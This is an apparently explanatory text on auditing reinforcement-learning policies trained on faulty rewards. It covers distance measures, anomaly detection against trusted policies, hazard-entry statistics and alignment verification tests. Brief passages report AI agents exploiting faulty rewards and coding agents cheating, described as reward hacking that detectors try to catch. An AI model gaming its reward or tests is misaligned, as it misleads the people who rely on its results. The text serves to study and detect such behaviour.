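In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), the task is to repair a pricing policy. The policy is a table with a target price for each combination of time, rooms left and market conditions, and every price starts at 120. A program proposes changes to the table and receives only summaries of how the price mix differs from that of a benchmark rule in 12 broad regions. It never receives revenue figures or the benchmark's price in a particular state.

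Zhu and Chang compared three such editors. One uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another runs a tree search over possible changes, and a simple "projection" converts the summaries directly into a table. They then measured the distance between price mixes, again from 0 to 2, over three different sets of states:

- Pooled distance compares the mixes over all test episodes together, with each policy in the states it reaches by itself.
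- Episode distance compares the mixes within each episode and then averages.
- Reference-state distance puts the edited policy in the states the benchmark visited and compares the mixes region by region.

| Policy | Revenue per room | Pooled distance | Episode distance | Reference-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (always 120) | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Projection | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
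| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tree search came closest to the benchmark on two of the three distances, but its revenue was 9% below the benchmark's and lower than the unchanged table's. The language model's policy earned so close to the benchmark's revenue that 5,000 test episodes showed no clear difference, yet its prices in the benchmark's states were slightly further off than the starting policy's. Its average price was 136, compared with the benchmark's 141, but it made up the difference by filling more rooms.

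The edited policy can match the benchmark's mix of prices while charging them in the wrong states. Suppose the benchmark charges 100 on a quiet day and 200 on a busy one, and the edited policy does the reverse. If both days belong to the same episode, the pooled and episode distances are zero. If both days also fall in the same region, the reference-state distance is zero too. That distance also leaves out states that only the edited policy reaches. The study doesn't establish which of these problems caused tree search's loss of revenue.

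Other results give more reason to doubt the pooled distance. An editor that changed randomly chosen regions had a pooled distance of 0.090, much lower than tree search, but its revenue was only 93.90. The editor also kept the candidates that brought the price mixes closer together, so its small pooled distance is mainly evidence that its search worked. An evaluator shouldn't use the same measure to select a policy and to approve it.

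When Zhu and Chang shuffled the summaries among the 12 regions, the language model's best policy still had a pooled distance of 0.294, but its revenue fell to 94.30. That run had a much smaller search budget, which may explain part of the drop. The main language-model result also comes from one run. The benchmark is a hand-written rule, not an optimum, so a policy that improved on it must differ from it somewhere.

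### Compare with a trusted policy

For most real tasks, nobody can compute the best policy. Pan and colleagues, who wrote the nine faulty rewards, designed an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly for this situation. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal. It must then classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

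The task covers 74 policies of different sizes, trained on faulty rewards for traffic control and epidemic response. One of the researchers labelled them by comparing their true returns and left out the unclear cases. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks, because these had reasonable true returns and did not exploit the faulty rewards.

The detectors run the unknown policy, 5 times for traffic and 32 times for the epidemic. At regular intervals they take the state it has reached and calculate the action probabilities of both policies there, P for the unknown one and Q for the trusted one. This amounts to weighting by the tested policy's visits. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

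JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(a) log(P(a)/M(a)) over all actions. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two policies have the same probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same action. The Hellinger distance is an alternative based on the square roots of the probabilities. The detector then uses either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of the values from all the steps as the anomaly score.

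Pan and colleagues report how often a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. This measure, called AUROC, would be 50% for random guessing.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
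| Highway merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and an evaluator with a new task can't know beforehand which detector will work. The percentages are also imprecise. In the first row, 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies make only 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair would change the result by almost 5 points.

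In the corridor, the range separates the direct route from a good policy more clearly than the mean does, because the direct route's fault lies in a single cell. Suppose the trusted policy chooses at random among its best moves. On the direct route, the divergence is 1 at L3 and about 0.31 at each of the four cells with ties, for a mean of 0.28 and a range of 1. A good policy that goes right to L3, up, and then along the upper row has a mean of 0.16 and a range of 0.31, entirely because a divergence counts ties as differences. The mean would be better for finding a policy that deviated slightly at every step.

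The distance from the trusted policy also doesn't show whether a difference is a fault or an improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the related point that penalizing a policy during training for leaving a reference policy limits the result unless the reference is already good. In an audit, a weak reference will lead to alarms about better policies.

When a learned medical policy departs from what doctors do, the disagreement among doctors can serve as a yardstick. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* compared the policy's disagreement with the average clinician to the disagreement among clinicians. The researchers then looked for states in which the policy's recommendation differed from the clinicians' most common choice, examined how patients in those states differed from the rest, and evaluated the policy separately on hospital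 stays that included those states.

Comparison can help even without a trusted policy. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked language models to find cheating in records of coding agents. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the best model scored 63% when it saw several runs side by side and 45% when it judged each run alone. Detectors in *RH-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark, reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.96, but these pool several sources of data. Pooling can reward a detector for telling easy cheating in one source from easy honest runs in another.

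Comparing actions has a more serious weakness in long tasks, where small differences can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in the insulin simulator that was only a little more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

They then trained new policies with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. When the penalty measured differences in actions, the best true return was −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the base policy's −72.6. When it measured differences in occupancy, the best true return was −47.6. Laidlaw and colleagues used these distances only to train policies, so the evidence for auditing is indirect. But a detector that compares only actions would have the same difficulty with the insulin policy, whose fault is much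 easier to see in the glucose levels.

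## Measure what the trajectories pass through

A trajectory diagnostic measures what happens during a run, such as the glucose levels in the insulin simulator. Checking for a hazard requires a log of the state at every time step. If the log keeps only the total reward of each run, nobody can find out afterwards when the policy entered a hazardous state.

### What to measure

| Diagnostic | How to measure it | Direct route |
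|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that enter a hazard | Runs with at least one entry, divided by all runs | 100% |
| Entries per run | Average number of moves into a hazard state | 2 |
| Time in the hazard | Average number of time steps in a hazard state | 2 |
| First entry | Number of the move that first enters a hazard | 4 |
| Closest approach | Fewest moves between the agent and a hazard at any point | 0 |
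| Worst-case cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | 4 points |

When a state is banned, the figure to use is the share of runs that enter it, because a single visit breaks the rule. The success rate should be reported too, since a run can fail without entering a hazard. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained agents to steer around a trap to a goal and measured crashes separately from successes. Some agents used reward models that had learned from ordinary runs, which rarely went near the trap. In the test, these agents never reached the goal and crashed into the trap 75% of the time, so a quarter of their runs failed without entering the trap. An agent whose reward model had learned from invented trajectories, including some through the trap, never entered it.

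The average number of entries per run matters more than the share of runs with an entry when each visit adds its own harm or risk. But the average doesn't determine the share. Suppose one agent takes the direct route, which has two entries, on half its runs and the detour on the rest, while another always enters L4 and then goes up. Both average one entry per run, but the first agent has an entry on 50% of its runs and the second on 100%.

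When the agent stays in the hazard, the time it spends there differs from the number of times it enters. If it pushes against the wall in L4 for ten moves before going on, it enters L4 once but spends 11 time steps there. Time is the better measure for harm that builds up, such as radiation exposure.

The first entry shows how long a supervisor has to step in. It also shows how long each test run must be, since stopping every run after three moves reveals nothing wrong with the direct route.

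Closest approach measures near misses. The detour passes through U4 and U5, which are each one move from a hazard. This is harmless as long as the agent never slips.

Worst-case cost is useful when runs differ from one another. All four policies in the next table have a full return of 88.

| Policy | Runs that enter a hazard | Entries per run | Entries per run, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour with two wasted moves | 0% | 0 | 0 |
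| Into L4, then up | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Direct | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Detour on nine runs in ten, back and forth between the hazards on the tenth | 10% | 0.8 | 8 |

On its bad runs, the last policy enters a hazard eight times in 14 moves, for a return of 70. It has the fewest entries on average of the three policies that enter a hazard, but by far the worst runs.

### The worst tenth of runs

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study this difference in simulated robots. Most safe reinforcement learning methods limit only the average cost of a run. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from five standard algorithms for 100 runs each. These are four of their results for a task in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards, with a cost limit of 25:

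| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The three policies with high returns score within about 1% of each other, and all of them exceed the limit even on average. CPO is the only policy that meets the limit on average, but its worst runs reach more than five times the limit. Each row averages only three training runs, so the differences between 110, 116 and 134 may be due to chance.

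The average over the worst tenth of runs can still obscure rarer failures. An agent that takes the direct route on 1 run in 100 averages 0.2 hazard entries in its worst tenth, because nine of every ten runs in that tenth have none. An evaluator should therefore also look at the single worst run.

### One changed action at L3

Two policies go right along the lower row as far as L3, where one continues right and the other goes up. They choose the same action in the corridor's other 16 cells.

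| After move | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at L3 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | L7 | goal | | |
| Up at L3 | L3 | U3 | U4 | U5 | U6 | U7 | U8 | goal |

After L3, the two routes share only the goal. The direct route visits eight cells before the goal, and four of them are not on the other route. Policy agreement counts only one disagreement, at L3, but the agent's position differs for the rest of the run.

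But a large difference in the cells visited isn't necessarily a fault. A policy that goes up at L0 visits U0, U1 and U2 instead of L1, L2 and L3, but it avoids the hazards and has the same return as one that goes up at L3. The evaluator should therefore compare visits to hazard states first.

To find the cause of a hazard entry, the evaluator can trace the run back from the first entry to the last state where the policy and the reference disagree. On the direct route, the first entry is at move 4, and the disagreement is one step earlier, at L3.

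### Calculate the probability exactly

When chance plays a part, one recorded run is no longer enough, but an evaluator who has a model of the environment can calculate the probability of a hazard entry without running the policy. Once the policy is fixed, the environment becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state:

P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions

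Let pₖ(s) be the probability that a run from state s enters a hazard within k steps. It is 1 if s is a hazard and 0 if s is the goal, where the run ends. For every other state, p₀(s) = 0 and

pₖ(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) pₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on overriding an agent's unsafe actions, points out that computing this probability takes one matrix multiplication per step. For a larger model, it suggests estimating the probability by sampling runs from the model.

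Suppose the corridor floor slopes towards the lower row. Each move now fails with probability 0.1, and the agent slides down a row instead, or stays put if it is already in the lower row. From U5, the probability of entering a hazard on the next move is 0.1. From U4, the agent slides into L4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches U5, where it runs the same risk again:

p₂(U4) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

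Continuing in this way gives the probabilities from L0 for the two policies that differ only at L3.

| Moves allowed (k) | Right at L3 | Up at L3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 99.96% | 16.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 19% |

The policy that goes up would have a perfect record in a test limited to four moves, so this kind of probability means little without its time limit.

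No policy that is certain to reach the goal can get below 19%, because the agent has to get past columns 4 and 5. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a useful figure for comparison, the lowest probability that any policy could achieve in the same number of steps. Here that figure is zero, since an agent can stay at L0 and push against the wall. The comparison is fairer if it covers only policies that complete the task.

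In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) makes the calculation for a neural network that decides each year which of three simulated bridges to repair. The network received a reward for every year in which all the bridges stood, minus a share of the repair costs. Gross's program looks up the policy's action in the first state and adds every state that can follow to a chain, with its probability, then does the same for each new state. The chain leaves out states that the policy can't reach, so it had 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model. The whole calculation took 51 seconds.

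| Event within 20 years | Probability |
|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 11.9% |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% |

A better policy could have reduced all three probabilities to zero. Gross invented most of the deterioration rates, so the percentages apply only to the simulated bridges.

The program requires a finite list of states and actions, and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random, by including every action the policy might take and weighting each by its probability. For continuous states, such as the angle of a pole, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups states and calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure.

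An exact probability doesn't explain why a policy acts as it does. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a policy achieved the best possible survival probability in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. Further tests showed that it relied mainly on the doses it had already given and much less on the patient's condition. This reliance could make it fail on patients unlike those in the data.

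### Ten thousand safe demonstrations

Recorded runs can be misleading about risk if somebody has selected them. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), an agent crosses an 8×8 grid from one corner to the opposite one and should avoid certain unsafe cells. On each step, it has a 20% chance of moving at random. The expert follows the best policy for the true reward and has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

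Zhou and Li used apprenticeship learning to infer a reward from 10,000 expert trajectories, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The trajectories were evidently selected for success, since about 2,460 of 10,000 randomly sampled 64-step expert runs would have entered an unsafe cell. Apprenticeship learning is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's. The resulting policy had an 82.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell.

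The fault lay in the learned weights, not in a deleted feature. The reward's four features were based on the distances to the two cells with the highest true rewards and the two with the lowest, so it could have given the unsafe region a low reward. But the algorithm learned weights that made only the goal area attractive and gave unsafe cells rewards similar to their neighbours'. The demonstrations included no examples of what to avoid.

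Zhou and Li add such examples automatically. A program calculates each new policy's probability of entering an unsafe cell. If this exceeds a chosen limit, the program produces a counterexample, which is a set of trajectories into unsafe cells whose combined probability is above the limit. The learning algorithm then looks for weights that move the policy's feature totals closer to the expert's and further from the counterexamples'. Each time a policy fails the check, the algorithm gives more importance to avoiding the counterexamples.

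With a limit of 20%, this produced a policy with a 19.0% probability of entering an unsafe cell, and with a limit of 5%, the probability fell to 4.2%. Both are below the expert's own 24.6%. Zhou and Li don't report returns for the grid, so it isn't known how much performance the safer policies gave up. They do report performance for two other tasks, CartPole and a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley:

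| Task | Limit on unsafe probability | Unsafe probability | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | None | 49.1% | Pole stays up for 165 steps |
| CartPole | 10% | 7.2% | 136 steps |
| CartPole | 5% | 0.04% | 83 steps |
| Mountain car | None | 69.2% | Reaches the top in 54 steps |
| Mountain car | 50% | 47.2% | 55 steps |
| Mountain car | 30% | 18.9% | 64 steps |
| Mountain car | 20% | 4.9% | Never arrives within 66 steps |

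In the mountain-car task, "unsafe" means driving too fast near either edge. The 50% limit lowered the probability of speeding by 22 percentage points and made the trip only one step longer, so an evaluator who looked only at trip length would hardly notice the difference. The safest policy for the car was to stay at the bottom of the valley, and for CartPole, to let the pole fall at once. Zhou and Li calculated the unsafe probabilities from models they built from sampled data, but the step counts come from 5,000 runs in the original simulators, so errors in the models would affect only the probabilities.

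### Rare harm

So far, every hazard entry in the corridor has cost exactly 2 points. Suppose instead that an entry usually does nothing but causes a loss of 200 points with probability 0.01. The expected loss per entry is still 2, so the direct route keeps its expected return of 88. The probability that a run suffers at least one harm is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

An evaluator who tests the direct route 100 times observes 200 hazard entries. The probability that none of them causes harm is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

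| Harms in 100 runs | Probability | Average return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 92 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 90 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 88 |
| 3 or more | 32.3% | 86 or less |

The detour always returns 90, so in about 40% of such tests the direct route looks at least as good, and it looks better when no harm occurs. The evaluator would need about 800 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to 1 point, half the true difference of 2 points.

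Average harm in the worst tenth of runs distinguishes the gamble from the fixed penalty. Both average 4 points of harm per run overall. With the fixed penalty, the worst tenth of runs also have 4 points each, but with the gamble they average 40, because all the harm falls in those runs.

#### What a clean test rules out

If each run does harm with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p after a clean test, look for the value at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

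(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe runs is 3% after 100 clean runs, so a true rate of 2% is still quite possible.

An evaluator should report the 3% as an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, describes a similar confusion about side effects that didn't occur in a trial. Regulators require the rule of three for these effects, which can make them seem more common than they are.

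Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean runs needed to show, with confidence C, that the rate is below p:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For the direct route's rate of 1.99%, this takes 150 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to safety tests of language models. A harm rate of 1% requires 299 test prompts, and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% could produce no harmful responses on a widely used 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

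Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, then 520 clean prompts are about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, they are only 1.3 times as likely, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

The formula assumes independent runs, and similar tests count for less. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which m is the number of tests in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group:

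effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. In the original corridor, 100 runs of the same policy from L0 all follow the same route, so they reveal no more hazard entries than a single run would.

### Count hazard entries before harms

An evaluator who counts hazard entries doesn't have to wait for the harm. The direct route enters a hazard on every run, so one run exposes it, while a 95% chance of seeing a harm takes 150 runs. The difference matters more when the agent takes the direct route only occasionally:

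| Share of runs on the direct route | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing an entry | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 150 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,504 |
| 1% | 299 | 15,053 |

The probability of harm is the probability of entering a hazard multiplied by the probability of harm after entering. The second factor is about 2% here, so harms are roughly 50 times rarer than runs with an entry. Recording entries also makes a clean test more informative. If 100 runs contain no hazard entries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of runs that enter a hazard. If runs that enter make no more than two entries each, the harm rate is at most 3% × 1.99%, or 0.06%. If the evaluator had recorded only harms, the limit on the harm rate would be 3%.

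The same pattern holds for the bridges. It would take 7 simulated 20-year runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bridge in poor condition, 24 to have the same chance of seeing one in critical condition, and 83 for a bridge failure.

Self-driving cars have to drive much further to demonstrate a low death rate than a low rate of injuries or crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. For injuries and crashes, a few million failure-free miles would be enough. By September 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Even then, the company's headline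 figure was for injury crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Counting entries has two weaknesses. It misses any harm that doesn't come through the states on the evaluator's list, so 100 runs without a visit to L4 or L5 don't rule out a danger in U6. The evaluator also has to know how often an entry leads to harm. In Gross's model, about one in ten runs with a bridge in poor condition ends in a failure, so treating every poor bridge as a failure would greatly overstate the danger. This second weakness doesn't apply to a banned hazard, because the entry itself breaks the rule.

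#### When entries are rare too

Some failures are too rare for plain counting, such as those of the CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starting positions. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in a simulator, then corrects for the change. In the corridor, the evaluator could raise the probability of harm per entry from 1% to 50%. Each harmful entry then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each harmless one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A run's weight is the product of the weights of its entries. Harm now occurs in three-quarters of the simulated direct runs, but the weighted average is still 1.99%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this method to put an upper limit on a policy's failure probability over a set of starting states, and needs fewer runs than plain counting.

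An evaluator who only wants examples of failure can choose the test scenarios most likely to produce them. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) predicts which scenarios those are from a stand-in that is easier to run than the real system, and corrects the predictions with a few real tests. In driving, robot-arm and walking-robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as the best alternative with the same number of real tests. The system fails much more often in these tests than in normal use, so the evaluator can't estimate its normal failure rate from them without correcting for how the scenarios were chosen.

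## Test the reward model in changed environments

The direct route's loss of 2 points and two hazard entries per run are specific to one corridor. But the omission is in the reward, so it carries over to any other environment where agents are trained on that reward. Suppose the hazard covers L2 to L7 instead of L4 and L5. The reduced reward stays the same, so an agent trained on it still walks along the lower row. It now earns 80 points, compared with 90 for the detour, and the loss rises from 2.2% to 11.1% of the best return.

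The loss identity explains the jump. The direct route saves two moves no matter how many hazard cells it crosses, but each one adds a penalty of 2.

| Hazard cells | Full return, direct route | Best full return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| L4 and L5 | 88 | 90 | 2.2% |
| L3 to L6 | 84 | 90 | 6.7% |
| L2 to L7 | 80 | 90 | 11.1% |
| U3 to U6 | 92 | 92 | 0% |

In the last layout, the hazard has moved to the upper row, which the direct route never enters. An agent trained on the faulty reward behaves perfectly there, so no test in that layout can expose the fault.

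*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it behaves as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

Changing how reliably moves work can have the same effect as changing the layout. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3×3 grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. When the agent may slip, the best policy for one of them incurs a penalty of 1 to keep away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

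### Choose layouts in which the feature decides

In a useful test layout, the suspected feature changes which action is best. The evaluator can check this before training anything by solving the layout with and without the feature and comparing the best actions. The layout with the hazard in the upper row fails this check for runs from L0.

The lengthened corridor passes it only if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the two saved moves. If the penalty is unknown, a layout in which routes tie is a more sensitive test. One such layout has the hazard back in L4 and L5 and the goal moved to U8. It has nine shortest routes of nine moves each, one for each column in which the agent can go up, and five of them enter a hazard. All nine earn 91 under the reduced reward, but any penalty above zero makes the four safe routes better. The evaluator should compare the values of the routes or train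 several agents, because a single agent may pick a safe route by luck.

The next step is to retrain or replan in the new layout with the reduced reward. The old policy may fail there simply because it has never seen the layout, so its failure wouldn't show that the reward is at fault. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in a simulated maze, policies trained in the old maze ran straight into it. The researchers therefore trained new policies in the changed maze on the same rewards.

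Training a new policy on a learned reward can reveal that the reward is faulty, even in the original environment. In the same study, two versions of one method each learned a reward and a policy together. These policies had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable only for the moves that the first policies made.

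Finally, the evaluator repeats the earlier checks. For the version of the direct policy that breaks ties to the right, they give:

| Check | Hazard in L4 and L5 | Hazard in L2 to L7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best return, from L0 | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| Hazard entries per run | 2 | 6 |
| Policy agreement, all cells equally | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Policy agreement, own visits from L0 | 87.5% | 37.5% |

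The policy hasn't changed, but in the longer hazard the best move from each of L1 to L5 is up, so the policy differs from the reference five times on the way instead of once.

Skalse and Abate also cite earlier work showing that behaviour in several environments narrows down which rewards could explain it more than behaviour in one does. Even behaviour in one layout can help check another. If a trusted expert takes the detour in the original corridor, the penalty must be at least 1, so the direct route must lose at least 4 points in the lengthened corridor.

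*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) turns this reasoning into a training method. The method finds all the feature weights under which the expert is nearly optimal, then chooses the policy whose worst return over those weights is highest. In the paper's example, the expert's route earns 100 under one possible reward and 70 under another, while a second route earns 90 under both. The method picks the second route. The new environment may differ from the expert's, as long as the same features describe both.

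### Alignment in every state

Trying out layouts one by one leaves open how many are enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the equivalent of a driving test, a short set of questions that establishes whether an agent's behaviour fits a person's reward. They call a policy π ε-aligned in an environment if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

with both values calculated under the person's reward. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

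Requiring this in every state is stricter than scoring only runs that start at L0. In the original corridor, the direct policy that breaks ties to the right is aligned within 2 points. The one that breaks them downward is aligned only within 4, because from U0 to U4 it walks into two hazards it could have avoided without extra moves. In the lengthened corridor, the figures are 10 and 12 points. But ε is still a difference in value, so it can be tiny even for a policy that always takes the direct route.

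For exact alignment, Brown and colleagues assume a rational agent, which takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward R′. The agent is aligned with a person whose reward is R if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. The rewards R′ that meet this condition form the aligned reward set. The condition covers every optimal policy because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, both good and bad. In the corridor, with the other weights fixed, the aligned set consists of all penalties above 1. A penalty of exactly 1 is excluded because it makes the direct route optimal as well as the detour.

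When both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the examiner can test membership without training or solving anything for the agent. For each state, the examiner takes a best action and a worse one and adds up the features that follow each if the agent then acts as the person would wish. Each pair gives one inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. At L3, going up leads to seven moves and no hazard entries, and going right leads to five moves and two entries, so an agent with a penalty of c′ per entry passes if 2c′ > 2. The reduced reward fails because its c′ is 0.

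Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the test can be short. For a grid with an island surrounded by water, two questions are enough, namely whether the agent prefers reaching the goal to wandering and whether it prefers dry land to water. In a driving simulator, with a simulated person, some tests classified every agent correctly, one of them with only six questions. A small pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

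The published inequalities have a gap where actions tie, as the corridor shows. With a penalty of 2, going right and going up are equally good at L4, so the test doesn't compare them. If the examiner's reference policy goes up at L4, the comparison at L3 is between two seven-move routes, one of which enters a hazard once. Any penalty above zero then passes, even 0.5, which leads the agent to take the direct route. The examiner can close the gap by also checking that the reference policy is optimal under the agent's weights.

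#### Why watching actions is not enough

Often the examiner can only put the agent in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment, because the policy may choose actions at random. An agent that goes up at L3 with probability 0.99 and otherwise goes right has about a 37% chance of giving 100 correct answers in a row. If the examiner can read the action probabilities instead, 17 checks are enough to determine whether the agent is exactly aligned in the corridor.

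Asking about only some states is riskier still. One heuristic that Brown and colleagues tested picks "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average action. In the corridor, that difference is 2.25 at L5, 1.75 at U4 and L6, and 1.25 at L3. With a threshold of 1.5, the examiner would leave out L3 and ask about the other three cells, where the direct policy that breaks ties to the right gives the correct answers.

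### Two environments can be enough

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to establish ε-alignment for a rational agent in all environments with the same states and reward, provided the examiner can build any environment. The actions, transitions and starting states may differ across the environments covered.

The construction uses gambles. First rescale the person's reward so that the worst state has r(s) = 0 and the best has r(s) = 1. In both test environments, the agent can either stay in its current state for ever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α. The two environments differ in α:

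First environment: α = r(s) − δ, so the agent should stay

Second environment: α = r(s) + δ, so the agent should gamble

where δ = ε(1 − γ)/2, and α never goes below 0 or above 1. If the discount factor varies between environments, δ has to suit the largest one. An agent that stays everywhere in the first environment and gambles everywhere in the second must value each state within δ of the person's rescaled reward. Differences that small can't add up to a loss of more than ε in any environment.

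In the corridor, for example, suppose each step is worth 99 in the goal, −1 in an ordinary cell and −3 in a hazard, so that an ordinary cell has r = 0.02. From an ordinary cell, the agent can either stay or take a gamble with a 1% chance of the goal and a 99% chance of a hazard. Under the full reward the gamble is worth −1.98 per step, so staying at −1 is better. Under the reduced reward a hazard is worth −1, the same as an ordinary cell, so the gamble is worth 0 and the agent takes it and fails.

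This works only if the tolerance is small. If δ is 0.02 or more, α in the first environment falls to zero, and the agent no longer has a reason to gamble. With γ = 0.99, that corresponds to an ε of about 4% of the largest possible return. With a tolerance of a few per cent, this test can therefore also fail to detect the missing penalty.

### What the proofs assume

The short tests with weights and preferences require the agent and the examiner to share a list of features, which they may not do when a feature has been omitted. If only the agent's reward lacks the hazard, the examiner can treat the hazard's weight as zero, and the test catches the fault. If the examiner's list lacks it too, both rewards agree and the agent passes. If the agent's reward has a feature that the examiner doesn't know about, such as a bonus for the upper row, the weights inferred from the agent's answers would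 be wrong.

Brown and colleagues reply that a robot can detect a missing feature and ask for it, but such methods find only features that people have acted on.

The theorem about two environments requires shared states but not shared features. That helps if the states record what matters. For the van, "on the school street" is a state, but "on the school street at closing time" is one only if the model includes the time of day. The examiner also has to know the correct reward for every state and build streets where a turn leads to the best or worst place in town with a chosen probability. This is possible in a simulator, but a learned policy may act badly there because it wasn't trained in such an unusual environment.

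The other large assumption is that the agent is rational. Jueng's agents were not rational under the reward they were trained on, because they headed for a pit that was worth less than the goal. Testing agents like these may show us something about the policy but very little about the reward.

### Compare the rewards directly

Another approach measures the distance between two reward functions directly, without using policies. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work because, as Arora and Doshi pointed out, rescaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Potential shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along a run, except for terms for the first and last states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the distance between two rewards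 should therefore sometimes be zero even when they are not identical.

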